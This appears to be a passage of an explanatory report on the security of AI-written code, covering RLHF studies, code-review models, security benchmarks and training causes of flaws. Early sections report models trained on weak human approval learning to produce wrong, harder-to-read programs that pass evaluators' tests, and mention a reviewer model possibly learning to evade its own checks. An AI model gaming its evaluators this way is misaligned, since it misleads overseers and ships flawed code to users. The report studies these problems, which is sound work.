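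Wen and colleagues used the evaluators' explanations to work out how training had changed the programs. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator tried, but afterwards wrong programs could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one case, a program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but the evaluator could see its mistake because it was in a short, clearly separated function.

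The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied on their tests, and training had made the programs more likely to pass those tests.

Obvious errors also became rarer. One problem asks whether a cinema clerk can give change to everyone in a queue. The program written before training looked back at the previous two customers even when there weren't two, and evaluators saw the faulty indexing at once. (Wen and colleagues say this error would crash the program. In Python, a negative index usually reads from the other end of the list, so the program would more often have given a wrong answer than crashed.) The trained model's program had no such obvious error and passed all five of the evaluator's tests, but it was also wrong.

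As a check, the researchers also trained the models with a reward for correctness, which for programming meant passing all the APPS tests. Correctness then improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The programming evaluators' confidence also matched the code's actual correctness better. The same training algorithm did much less damage with this better reward, which suggests that the weak reward caused the problem.

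### Objections to the experiment

The students had only ten minutes to judge an unfamiliar algorithm, and with more time they would probably have rejected more of the wrong programs. Wen and colleagues consider the limit reasonable and point out that much public feedback comes from untrained users who spend about a minute. OpenAI's contractors spent 50 minutes and still missed many inserted bugs. But the two studies measured different things, so we can't tell from them how much an extra 40 minutes would have helped the students.

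The models were small, even for 2024. A larger model might have gained more in correctness, because it could solve more of the problems if the reward favored correct solutions. But the small programming model also became more correct with the right reward, so its size doesn't fully explain why it failed to improve with the weaker reward. A larger model's remaining mistakes could also be subtler, as OpenAI reported of ChatGPT.

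The programming result is limited as evidence about ChatGPT because no person's preference entered the reward directly. Wen and colleagues defend the two-test rule by showing that it correlated with evaluators' judgements at 0.59, nearly as well as evaluators' judgements correlated with one another, at 0.63. Actual correctness correlated with the judgements at 0.49. But a correlation is weak evidence about the programs that training produces by exploiting the difference between the rule and evaluators' judgements.

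The rule also did not take readability into account, so it did not encourage the model to keep its code readable. ChatGPT's trainers liked answers that looked comprehensive, so a reward model based on their rankings would more likely encourage tidy programs with plenty of comments. Such programs could also hide a flaw, though differently from the tangled ones in the experiment.

A more damaging objection is that the experiment's code had major bugs. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that these bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. They argue that the bugs may explain a significant portion of the findings. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.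 They do accept the general argument that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

The check with the correct reward only partly addresses this. It suggests that the training algorithm worked, but it would not reveal a mistake in how the researchers set up the weaker rewards. The percentages in the table are therefore a poor estimate of RLHF's effect on ChatGPT's code, but the programming experiment is still a plausible illustration of what can happen when the reward is based on as little checking as a hurried reviewer does.

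### Knowledge, time and presentation

A rater may approve a flawed program because they don't know that type of flaw exists, don't have time to find it, or are misled by how the program looks. More time helps only if the rater knows what to look for. Suppose a rater who knows about a type of flaw has a 50% chance of finding it in each ten minutes of looking, and a rater who doesn't know about it never finds it. Extending the review from ten minutes to twenty raises the first rater's chance from 50% to 75% but doesn't help the second.

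| Raters who know about the flaw | Found within 10 minutes | Found within 50 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | 87% |
| 20% | 10% | 19% |

In the second row, the detection rate stays at or below 20% however long the review takes. That is below the break-even rate of about 23% in the earlier example of a secure and a vulnerable program, so longer reviews would not have been enough.

Real raters sometimes discover an unfamiliar flaw by experimenting, so the ceiling is not absolute, but ordinary tests seldom expose a vulnerability.

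Presentation matters mostly for raters who would otherwise have recognized the flaw. In the /safedir function, a comment describes the next line as checking whether the file is inside the safe directory, and a hurried expert might trust the comment. A rater who has never thought about neighbouring directories with similar names would probably approve the line even without the comment.

Lack of knowledge is therefore probably the most important reason raters miss vulnerabilities. This is an inference, since neither McAleese and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues reported security flaws separately. In the CriticGPT study, short reviews ranked ahead of missing knowledge as a cause of missed bugs, but that ranking applies to bugs that the contractors themselves had been able to invent.

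A critic helps reviewers catch problems they don't know about, because checking a specific warning is easier than thinking of it. Any Python programmer who reads that similarly named directories can defeat `startswith` can confirm it in a minute by trying `/safedir_other`.

### Reviewers that can run the code

One possible improvement is to use raters with software engineering experience, like those who judged code for HelpSteer3-Preference. OpenAI's published work has focused more on automatic reviewers. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that OpenAI trained as part of two coding models, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

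Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and not suitable for practical use. CriticGPT was given a single short program, whereas the new reviewer can read all the files in a project's repository and run code. When the researchers gave GPT-5 these abilities, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and dedicated training improved the results further. A reviewer with this access can check whether a file path comes from a trusted setting or from a stranger on the internet, which InstructGPT's raters could not know.

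The best reviewer for a developer is not necessarily the best one for training. For developers, Trębacz and colleagues want comments that maximize

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct warning saves 60 minutes, checking any warning takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A warning with probability p of being correct then saves 60p − 10 − 20(1 − p) minutes on average, so it is worth showing only if p is above 37.5%. This rule could suppress a warning about an unlikely but serious vulnerability, unless the value assigned to a correct warning includes the damage an attack could do.

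Because a false alarm during training doesn't interrupt anyone's work, Trębacz and colleagues accept checks that are too sensitive in order to catch as many mistakes as possible. The checks can also use extra information about the task, so they don't have to guess what the user wanted. By late 2025, OpenAI was relying on automated checks to reduce errors when it trained models to write code, and no longer depended only on what trainers noticed. The researchers warn that optimizing too hard against such checks could make a model's code overly cautious or stylized.

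The reviewer finds real problems in code written by models. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by the Codex tool, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of its comments on code written by people. These numbers don't measure how many flaws the reviewer missed, and an author may accept a wrong comment.

OpenAI also tested the reviewer on problems that people had already confirmed. Even with little compute, it found a large share of the serious ones. As compute decreased, its performance fell faster on Codex's code than on human code. This test, like the set of natural errors in the CriticGPT study, leaves out any flaw that everyone had overlooked.

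Codex's code generator and reviewer are the same underlying model, trained for different tasks. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to get around its own checks. They have no clean way to measure this directly, so they compare how often the reviewer's comments lead to changes in Codex's code and in human code. A type of vulnerability that the model doesn't recognize in either kind of code would not affect that comparison.

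## Testing whether generated code is secure

If reviewers overlook a type of flaw, their judgements can't show how common it is. Researchers counting vulnerabilities in generated code therefore use tests that depend less on a reader's attention. Some have a model complete a short piece of code, then check the result with a static analyser, a program that looks for flaws in code without running it. Others have the model write a complete program, which they then attack. In the newest design, an agent (a model that can open files, edit them and run commands) rebuilds a feature of a real project whose programmers once made a security mistake.

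The share of insecure results reported in recent headlines ranges from 27% to 87%. Much of this variation comes from differences between the tests, and some comes from differences between the models.

### Completing a snippet and scanning it

The first widely known result came from *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, a 2021 study by Pearce and colleagues of the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot. Copilot then ran on OpenAI's Codex, and the study appeared more than a year before ChatGPT. The researchers wrote 89 unfinished programs that Copilot could complete safely or unsafely. A program might stop just before it looks up a user in a database. The unsafe completion pastes the user's text into the database command, which lets an attacker add commands of their own (SQL injection). The safe one passes the text separately, as data. Copilot produced 1,689 programs, which the researchers checked mostly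 with CodeQL, a static analyser, and they found about 40% vulnerable.

The researchers chose every scenario for its chance of going wrong, so the figure does not mean that 40% of the code Copilot wrote for its users was vulnerable. If one in 20 everyday completions carried such a risk, a failure rate of 40% would make 2% of all completions vulnerable. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes in its comparison of security benchmarks that the Copilot study also did not test whether the programs worked.

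A static analyser makes mistakes in both directions. Many analysers trace data from a user's input to a risky operation, such as opening a file, and look for a safeguard in between. An analyser that accepts any prefix check after `abspath` as a safeguard would pass the flawed /safedir function. It might also raise a false alarm about sound code because the safeguard is in a file it wasn't given. If t is the true share of vulnerable programs, the share it reports is

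reported = t × (share of flaws it finds) + (1 − t) × (false alarm rate)

An analyser can estimate the overall share of vulnerable programs closely and still misclassify many individual programs. Suppose 30% of programs are vulnerable, and the analyser flags 70% of those and 10% of the secure ones. It flags 21% + 7% = 28% of all programs, close to the true 30%. But a quarter of the programs it flags are secure, and it misses 30% of the vulnerable ones.

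### Attacking a complete program

BaxBench, a benchmark from 2025, tests generated code by attacking it. A successful attack is much harder to dispute than an analyser's warning. The benchmark combines 28 descriptions of a web backend, the part of a web application that runs on a server, with 14 programming frameworks in six languages, for a total of 392 tasks. For each task, the model writes the whole backend. The testing software starts it, sends ordinary requests to check that it works, and then runs attacks that security experts prepared. OpenAI's o1, the best model at the time, wrote a working backend in 62% of the tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded against around half of each model's working programs.

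A failed attack is weaker evidence of security than a successful attack is of vulnerability. A backend that used the flawed /safedir function would pass if the only attack on it was a path containing "..". BaxBench covers 13 types of weakness, according to Zhao and colleagues, so a program can resist every attack in it and still be vulnerable to something else.

Ong and Vikati (2026) used the same approach on two coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4. They had each agent build a web application with logins, file uploads, search and administrator controls. The prompts described these features but left the security decisions to the agent. The researchers then ran 33 attacks on each finished application. Both agents passed 92% to 96% of the tests when they used FastAPI, a Python framework, but only 73% to 75% when they used Next.js, a JavaScript one. Ong and Vikati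 trace about half of this gap to protections that FastAPI supplies automatically, so the scores only partly reflect the agents' own skill. The experiment covered only one kind of application, so it can't show how either agent performs in general.

### Rebuilding a feature that once had a hole

In BaxBench, models write programs from scratch, whereas most programmers add to existing code. Zhao and colleagues built the SusVibes benchmark to test vibe coding, in which a person describes the software they want and an agent writes it with little review. Its tasks come from the history of public Python projects.

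The researchers began with about 20,000 records of repaired vulnerabilities and kept the Python repairs that changed the project's tests as well as its code, since the new tests probably check for the flaw. For each repair, they took the version just before it, which worked but was vulnerable. One agent deleted the whole feature that contained the flaw. A second agent, told not to mention security, wrote a request for the missing feature in the style of an ordinary issue report. A third compared the request with the repaired code. If the repaired code did anything the request didn't call for, the process started again with a larger deletion.

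The researchers then ran the tests on three versions of the project and kept a task only if the results came out like this:

| Version | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feature deleted | Fail | Fail |
| Vulnerable original | Pass | Fail |
| Repaired by the programmers | Pass | Pass |

This left 200 tasks. People then read the security tests, because a test written alongside one repair may fail a different repair that is just as safe. They rewrote some tests, and 186 tasks remained. The average project has 236,000 lines of code. The finished feature takes 175 lines on average and has to pass an average of 67 functional tests and 3.5 security tests.

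In a task from the web framework Django, an agent had to write the function that checks a password against its stored form. When an account has no usable password, the repaired version still does the usual slow calculation before it refuses. SWE-Agent, an open agent framework, used the model Claude 4 Sonnet and produced a version that refused immediately. The function works, but an attacker who times the responses can discover which of these usernames exist, because Django takes longer to respond when a username doesn't exist. A functional test that checks only the answer can't detect this.

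The security tests in SusVibes check only for the flaw that the project's programmers later fixed. A solution that avoids this flaw but contains another vulnerability counts as secure, so the true share of secure solutions could be lower than the score. Any test that is still too closely tied to the original fix can wrongly fail a secure solution, which makes the score too low.

### Three percentages from one set of results

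Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks. Of its solutions, 180 work, and 60 of those are also secure. The secure-and-working rate, which Zhao and colleagues call SecPass, is

60 / 200 = 30%

The other 120 working solutions are vulnerable, so the share of working code with a vulnerability is

120 / 180 = 67%

The 30% rate is more useful to a company choosing an agent, because it also counts failures to produce anything usable. But someone whose new program has just passed its functional tests needs the second figure, and can expect a vulnerability two times in three.

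Including broken code in the scan changes the pass rate. If the scanner classifies the working solutions correctly and finds nothing wrong with 15 of the 20 broken ones, the pass rate is 75 / 200 = 37.5%. Broken code can easily pass such a scan because it may lack the risky operation, such as opening a file. An agent that wrote only empty functions would have a 100% pass rate and a secure-and-working rate of 0%.

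Zhao and colleagues' results for four models, all run with SWE-Agent, show how much the choice of figure matters:

| Model | Working | Secure and working | Working code that is vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1% | 12.9% | 65% |
| Kimi K2 | 21.5% | 5.4% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.3% | 6.5% | 65% |

Claude 4 Sonnet produced almost twice as many solutions that were both working and secure as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a larger share of its working code was vulnerable. Zhao and colleagues tested whether this was because Gemini had solved easier tasks, which might also be easier to make secure. They compared the models only on tasks that all four had solved and averaged the results over three agent frameworks. Gemini's solutions were secure 30.4% of the time and Claude's 18.3%, so easier tasks don't explain the whole difference. The comparison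 covers few tasks, though, because Gemini solved only 34 of the 186 with SWE-Agent.

Larger changes were harder to get right. Of the 33 tasks whose finished feature touched more than two files, Claude 4 Sonnet with SWE-Agent solved ten, and only one of those solutions was secure.

The feature requests in this experiment did not mention security, but the agents' general instructions included a short reminder to consider it.

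### SusVibes tasks on models of 2026

SusVibes appeared at a peer-reviewed conference in 2026, but the newest model it tested, Gemini 3 Pro, dates from November 2025. Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for coding agents, has since run newer models on a 200-task edition of the benchmark. The first two rows below come from Compagna (2026), *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, and the others from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. The last column follows from the two before it.

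| Agent and model | Working | Secure and working | Working code that is vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% | 64% |
| SWE-Agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 86% |

The newer models are clearly better at security, although more than half of their working solutions still fail the security tests. GPT-5.5 wrote far more working code in Cursor, a commercial code editor, than in OpenAI's own Codex, but nearly all the additional working solutions were vulnerable, so the share of solutions that both worked and were secure hardly changed.

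A secure solution can differ from a vulnerable one only in the order of two steps, as one of Fable 5.1's successes shows. A Python library that removes dangerous code from web pages used to clean the text first and standardize its characters afterwards. An attacker could write a script tag in full-width characters, a wide form of the alphabet used in East Asian typesetting. The cleaning step did not detect the tag, and the next step converted it into a working one. The library's programmers fixed this by standardizing the characters first. Fable 5.1 rebuilt the method of about 300 lines with the steps in the safe order, and also removed control characters that could help an attacker get past the cleaning step. Compagna reports that no other agent tested had solved this task securely.

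The fixes behind these tasks have been public for years, so a model may have read them in training. Endor Labs has another language model judge whether a suspicious solution was recalled or looked up, and removes confirmed cases from the score. It also uses a few tasks as traps. Their security tests require details that a model is unlikely to guess, so a solution that passes probably came from memory or from a copy of the fix.

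These corrections reversed the order of the top two models. Before the removals, Opus 5 led Fable 5.1 with a secure-and-working rate of 46.4% to 41.3%. Afterwards, it trailed 32.4% to 37.4%. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 179 scored tasks, which would mean a gap of only nine tasks, and each model attempted each task once. The order of the two is therefore uncertain. Fable 5.1's improvement over Fable 5.0, which scored 19.6%, is harder to attribute to chance.

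Comparing results published months apart is also risky because the scoring changes. Endor Labs' *Claude Opus 4.7 sets new records* reports that the model, used in Cursor, produced code that was both working and secure 22.9% of the time. The company's later table lists 18.4% for the same model and tool.

### Whether people would do better

None of these scores shows that agents write less secure code than people. In every SusVibes task, the project's own programmers wrote the original vulnerable code. Zhao and colleagues kept only tasks in which that code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, so by the same scoring, the programmers' versions before the repair were 100% working and 0% secure.

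The scores don't show that agents are better either, because the researchers selected the features where people had left a flaw. Suppose people and agents each independently leave a flaw in 10% of all features. Agents would then avoid a flaw in 90% of the features where people had left one, and vice versa.

The agents actually score far below 90%, which suggests that many of these features are hard for anyone to secure and that the original mistakes were not due only to carelessness.

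A fair comparison would give people and agents the same requests before anyone knew where the flaws would appear. Perry and colleagues came closer to this, but their group without an assistant was small, and the assistant used a model older than ChatGPT.

### Veracode's rounds of 2025 and 2026

The snippet test has survived in a much larger form. Veracode, a company that sells code scanners, has published regular rounds since July 2025. According to ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks*, the company takes existing functions and replaces part of each with a comment that describes the missing code, which the model then has to write. The tasks cover Java, JavaScript, C# and Python, and four types of weakness:

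- SQL injection (CWE-89),
- weak or broken cryptography (CWE-327),
- cross-site scripting (CWE-80), in which a website displays a user's text in a way that lets it run as a program in another visitor's browser, and
- log injection (CWE-117), in which an attacker's input adds false entries to a program's log.

*LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), Veracode's release for its July 2026 testing round, states that the prompts did not mention security. Veracode also tested the models without the tools, checks or human review that a developer might add.

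In October 2026, Veracode (2026) reported that 18 models passed an average of 62% of the tasks, up from 56% in July. It called this the first meaningful gain since the series began. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite came last at 44%.

Veracode tested 11 models in July and a different set of 18 in October, so the rise partly reflects which models it chose. Qwen 3.7-Max, which scored lowest in July with 50%, scored 50% again in October, as one would expect if the improvement came from newer models and not from easier tests.

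Veracode presents 73% as a record that beats the 68% of GPT-5.5 in July 2026. But in November 2025, Veracode (2025) had already reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini and 70% for GPT-5 on a set of 80 tasks. The best score has therefore risen by one percentage point in a year, which is less than one task out of 80. More importantly, several companies' models now come close to a level that only OpenAI's had reached.

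GPT-5-chat, which answers without first working through the problem, scored 52% in the 2025 round, 18 to 20 points below the reasoning versions of GPT-5. In TechRadar's *Why LLMs are plateauing*, a Veracode executive takes this gap as a sign that reasoning drives the improvement, though he adds that OpenAI may also have trained the reasoning models on secure examples. The July 2026 round makes reasoning look less decisive. Reasoning models averaged 56% and the others 51%, a difference that can't easily account for the much larger gap between versions of GPT-5.

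Veracode attributes most of the October gain to cross-site scripting, where the pass rate rose to 18%, from 15% in July according to its *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026). The other rates stayed at 87% for cryptography, 84% for SQL injection and 13% for log injection.

Veracode probably calculated these four rates over all the models it has tested since 2025, not just the 18 new ones. The four rates average only 50.5%, although the 18 models averaged 62%. Also, if each type of weakness had an equal number of tasks, a three-point rise in one of them would lift the overall average by less than one point, not six. If the rates do cover all the models, the newest ones must have improved by far more than three points. For example, if 100 earlier models averaged 15% on cross-site scripting and 18 new ones raised the average to 18%, the new ones averaged about 35%. A 20-point improvement on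 a quarter of the tasks would lift the overall average by five points, most of the six-point rise. The newest models would still fail about two cross-site scripting tasks in three.

Alongside its security scores, Veracode reports a syntax pass rate, the share of programs that compile. It describes the code's functionality as near perfect, but code can compile and still do the wrong thing, so its results can't be used to calculate how many programs are both secure and working.

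Veracode's commercial interest shows most clearly in its advice. In its October release, the company argues that a mid-range model combined with Veracode's scanning is a better choice than the best model without any checks. That may well be true, but the test did not compare the two options.

### Complete applications

Two security companies have had agents build whole applications, and their findings look rather different from Veracode's. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes a test by DryRun Security, which sells an AI tool for reviewing code. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each built a web application for tracking children's allergies and an online racing game. The agents delivered their work as 30 pull requests, which are sets of changes submitted for review. DryRun's tool checked each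 one, and 26 contained at least one vulnerability.

One pull request contains many security decisions, so a rate of 87% per pull request does not mean these agents are worse than the models in Veracode's test. If a pull request contains ten such decisions and the agent gets each one wrong 18% of the time, at least one will be wrong in 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or about 86%, of pull requests.

DryRun's total of 143 issues also needs careful interpretation, because it comes from 38 scans of the same applications as they grew. The final scans of the six applications found 53 issues in total. Some of those may have been there at the start, since the allergy application had nine issues before the agents began and eight when Codex finished.

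The most widespread problem was broken access control, which let people reach data or functions they had no right to use. The agents often let anyone delete or change data without logging in. In the game, their code accepted scores and balances from the player's browser without checking them. Every version of both applications also contained code to limit how many requests a user could send, but no agent had connected it to the rest of the program. A static analyser that searches for known dangerous lines would probably miss this, because the error is a missing line.

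Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* reports that the company Theori tested 28 applications built by five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Theori's scanning platform, Xint, initially flagged 8,827 problems. Theori merged the duplicates and wrote working attacks to confirm what remained, which left 434 vulnerabilities, or about 16 per application. Because some of the discarded reports were duplicates, the 95% reduction is not a false-alarm rate, but it does show that a scanner's raw count is a poor measure of how many vulnerabilities the code contains.

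Injection flaws were rare, although Theori's researchers had expected to find them everywhere. The most common problem was resource exhaustion, at 21% of the findings. It lets an attacker overload a server or run up its owner's bill because the program sets no limits. Exposed secrets, such as passwords and signing keys written into the code, made up nearly half of the critical findings. One common type of access-control flaw, which lets a user reach other people's data, accounted for 11% of the findings in small applications and 28% in a large content management system.

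Veracode couldn't have found most of these problems, because it tested for four types of weakness. Three are forms of injection, and none is access control, leaked secrets or resource exhaustion. The two companies' results on SQL injection broadly agree. Models passed 84% of Veracode's SQL injection tasks, and Help Net Security reports that the models Theori tested used safe database commands without being told to.

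Veracode's and Theori's results differ on cross-site scripting, which most models failed to prevent in Veracode's test but which barely appeared in Theori's. This may be partly because Veracode's models had to complete a function somebody else had started, whereas an agent that builds an application can choose a framework that automatically makes users' text harmless. The results of Ong and Vikati support this explanation, as the framework made a large difference to their scores. Theori also required a working attack, which probably excluded some flaws that a scanner would report, such as log injection, where the harm is harder to demonstrate.

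Theori's percentages are shares of the vulnerabilities it found, whereas Veracode's are success rates. Suppose an application has 20 flaws, including eight injection flaws and four access-control flaws. If a newer model avoids all eight injection flaws, the share of access-control flaws rises from 20% to 33%, even though the model is no worse at access control.

SecurityWeek describes the large application as Gnuboard7, an existing PHP program that the agents were supposed to make more secure. Some of its access-control flaws could therefore have come from the people who wrote it, which further complicates the 28% figure.

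Still, there is good reason to expect more of these flaws in larger applications. An application has to check a user's permissions at every endpoint, meaning each address at which it accepts requests. If an agent includes the check 99% of the time, an application with ten endpoints has about a 90% chance of having no gaps. With 300 endpoints, the chance is about 5%. If the same agent were tested on one endpoint at a time, it would pass 99% of the time.

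## Which part of training the flaws come from

A security test of a finished model measures how often its code is vulnerable, but not which stage of training is responsible. One explanation blames the conversations on which OpenAI trained ChatGPT:

1. The base model learned insecure patterns from public code.
2. The training conversations seldom asked for secure code or showed it.
3. Raters seldom noticed when an answer was insecure.
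4. Reinforcement learning therefore did not favour secure code.
5. So ChatGPT writes insecure code because of its training conversations.

The evidence for these premises is uneven, and the conclusion claims more than they support.

### Insecure patterns in public code

Good evidence supports the first premise. *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) follows a piece of code vulnerable to path traversal that appears many times on GitHub in different styles. The researchers asked several popular chatbots for such code without mentioning security, and 76 of the 80 answers had the flaw. When they asked for a secure version from the start, 56 of 80 still had it. Because chatbots have also been fine-tuned, the experiment shows that they reproduce the pattern but only suggests where they learned it.

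*Taught by the Flawed* (Xia and Alalfi, 2025) measured how common such patterns are by running Bandit, a static analyser, on 113,811 Python functions from a public collection. Bandit flagged about 6% of them. Most functions do nothing an attacker could exploit, which may explain why this rate is lower than the failure rates in security tests. If only 15% of the functions did something risky, an overall rate of 6% would mean that 40% of the risky ones were flawed. A base model that imitates its training text would then write the flawed version in about 40% of risky cases.

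Xia and Alalfi also fine-tuned two copies of CodeT5, a small code model, one on all the functions and one on only those that Bandit hadn't flagged. They gave each copy five prompts. When the task was to look up a user in a database, the copy trained on all the functions pasted the username into the database command, while the other passed it separately. The safer answer still needed correcting because it repeated the same condition several times. Most of the other outputs were too broken to judge, and the researchers call their evidence weak. CodeT5 had also been pretrained before they began, so their filter didn't cover all its training data.

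A Veracode executive, writing in TechRadar, adds that public code includes programs that are insecure on purpose, such as WebGoat, a Java application for teaching security. Many models pass fewer than 30% of Veracode's Java tasks, compared with about 55% of tasks overall. He attributes the low Java pass rates to the language's age, since much Java code was written before SQL injection was widely known. That is plausible, but the Java tasks could also be harder, and the article includes no measurements of the training data.

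### What the conversations and raters contributed

OpenAI documented that InstructGPT's data contained little code, but it did not document the same for the conversations it added for ChatGPT. The claim that those conversations seldom demonstrated secure code is therefore inferred from InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor. The claim also concerns data from 2022, and OpenAI has since changed where its training answers come from and how it checks code.

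The claim that raters missed vulnerabilities is also an inference, but Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested something close to it in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*. Three developers judged each of 207 pairs of programs. In each pair, one program had a vulnerability found by a static analyser, and the other was a version in which GPT-4o had fixed it. Almost all the developers in the study had more than two years' programming experience, and none reported low confidence in their security judgements.

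The developers marked 73.9% of the pairs as equally secure. They scored 59.7% in total, including about 37 percentage points from ties, which earned half credit. They therefore picked the secure program in about 23% of the pairs and the vulnerable one in about 3%. They were usually right when they saw a difference, but they saw one in only about a quarter of the pairs, even though their task was to compare security. OpenAI's raters, whose form had no field for security, probably noticed less. But some of the ties may have been correct, because an analyser can flag code that no attacker could exploit.

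The fourth premise, that the reward model learned nothing about security beyond what raters consciously noticed, is the weakest. Reward models are built from language models and, as Paul and colleagues point out, bring extensive knowledge from pretraining, which may include some knowledge of security. Secure programs may also look more thorough to raters. In either case, reinforcement learning could favour secure code a little. The effect may well have been small in 2022, since Paul and colleagues found that even recent reward models had limited skill at judging anything but correctness.

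Paul and colleagues write that, after pretraining, developers of later models mostly reward code for running correctly and have largely avoided training for other qualities. If so, training can fail to reward security even when no human rates the code.

### From a missing lesson to a cause

Premises 2 to 4 each describe something missing from training. An omission can explain why a flaw survived, but not how it got there. If a supplier sends a factory cracked parts and the factory's inspectors don't check for cracks, the missing check helps explain why customers receive cracked parts, but not how the parts cracked.

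The rival explanation is that the flaws come from pretraining. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models, traces the insecurity to public code and argues that once a model has learned insecure patterns, later training faces "an uphill battle". On this view, RLHF leaves most of the flaws in place because they are hard to remove after pretraining.

Both explanations accept that the base model has bad habits. They differ over what later training did to those habits, and what it could have done. That leaves three possibilities, which predict different results if a base model and its later versions take the same security test:

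| Explanation | After ordinary fine-tuning | After ordinary RLHF | After fine-tuning with security examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later training added flaws | Less secure than the base | Less secure than the base | No clear prediction |
| Inherited and easy to remove | About the same | About the same | Much more secure |
| Inherited and hard to remove | About the same | About the same | Slightly more secure |

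Testing only the base model and the RLHF version isn't enough to tell the last two rows apart. That requires an experiment that adds the missing lesson to training.

### Six models before and after fine-tuning

*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment, though without reinforcement learning. Six open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters were each fine-tuned in two ways. One version learned only from ordinary instructions and answers. For this version, the three coding models were trained on 33,000 programming examples. The three general models were trained on 18,000 conversations between real users and models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so they imitated answers from commercial chatbots much like ChatGPT.

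The other version also learned from 1,268 security examples, a method the researchers call SafeCoder. Each example has an instruction, a secure program and a vulnerable one that does the same job. In one, the task is to generate an RSA encryption key, and the programs differ only in the key's length, which is 2,048 bits in the secure program and 1,024 in the vulnerable one. The instructions the researchers generated don't mention security, so the model learns to write secure code by default.

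Training raises the probability of the tokens that make the secure program secure. It also adds a loss of −ln(1 − p) for each token that makes the other program vulnerable, where p is the probability the model gives that token. This loss is 1.20 if the model gives the short key length a probability of 0.7, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.1. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no such term, so it lowers the probability of a bad token only as a side effect of raising others.

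The researchers then had each model write 100 programs for each of 60 risky tasks and checked them with CodeQL. These are the percentages of secure programs:

| Model | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With security examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 55.6 | 62.9 | 92.1 |
| StarCoder-3B | 60.3 | 68.3 | 93.0 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.0 | 66.6 | 91.2 |
| Phi-2 | 67.1 | 69.9 | 90.9 |
| Llama2-7B | 55.8 | 59.2 | 89.2 |
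| Mistral-7B | 55.5 | 63.1 | 89.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the security scores of all six models by 3 to 10 percentage points, although none of it aimed at security. A gain of 3 points amounts to less than two of the 60 tasks, so the smaller improvements may be noise. The base models' low scores fit the view that the flaws are inherited from pretraining, and the last column suggests that the flaws are fairly easy to remove. The security examples hardly affected scores on ordinary programming tests.

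The number of examples was small even by the standards of 2022. InstructGPT had 12,725 prompts with demonstrations, so a similar set of security examples would have increased that total by about a tenth.

### How far the security lesson spreads

For their main test, He and colleagues chose tasks that covered the same types of flaw as the security examples. The examples made little difference on types the models had not trained on. StarCoder-1B fell from 61.4% to 57.4%, CodeLlama and Phi-2 barely moved, and only Mistral improved clearly, from 57.7% to 67.4%. When the researchers gave Phi-2 only an older set of examples, covering nine types of flaw, it scored 69.2% on the main test, no better than with ordinary fine-tuning.

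The examples seem to have corrected particular habits one at a time. If the base models had already had a general ability to write secure code that ordinary conversations failed to bring out, training them to avoid some flaws should have reduced the others too. If each habit did need its own examples, a handful of security conversations would not have been enough for ChatGPT, and its developers would have had to cover each common type of flaw.

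*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) retests SafeCoder models on Python tasks and counts any problem that either of two analysers finds, whereas He and colleagues counted only the flaw each task was designed to provoke. On one set of tasks, SafeCoder lowered the share of insecure programs by only 4 to 7 percentage points compared with the base models. On another, three of the four SafeCoder models produced a higher share of insecure programs than their base models, with CodeLlama's rising from 47.8% to 69.2%. A score of about 90% therefore means that a model avoids the flaws it was taught to avoid, not that nine in ten of its programs are secure.

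But the same work also found that training on some types of weakness can reduce others. The researchers had GPT-4o write about 10,000 pairs of secure and insecure programs covering 431 types of weakness, with an explanation of each flaw. They removed every type that appeared in two of their tests and trained StarCoder2-7B on the rest. Its share of insecure programs on one of these tests still fell from 56.3% to 16.6%. When no types were removed, it fell to 11.4%. Some of the remaining types were probably closely related to those removed, and learning to explain a flaw before writing code may also have helped.

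*Secure-Instruct* (2025) falls somewhere between these results. Fine-tuning CodeLlama-7B on automatically generated secure examples raised its share of secure programs from 47.6% to 69.8% on a test covering 44 types of weakness.

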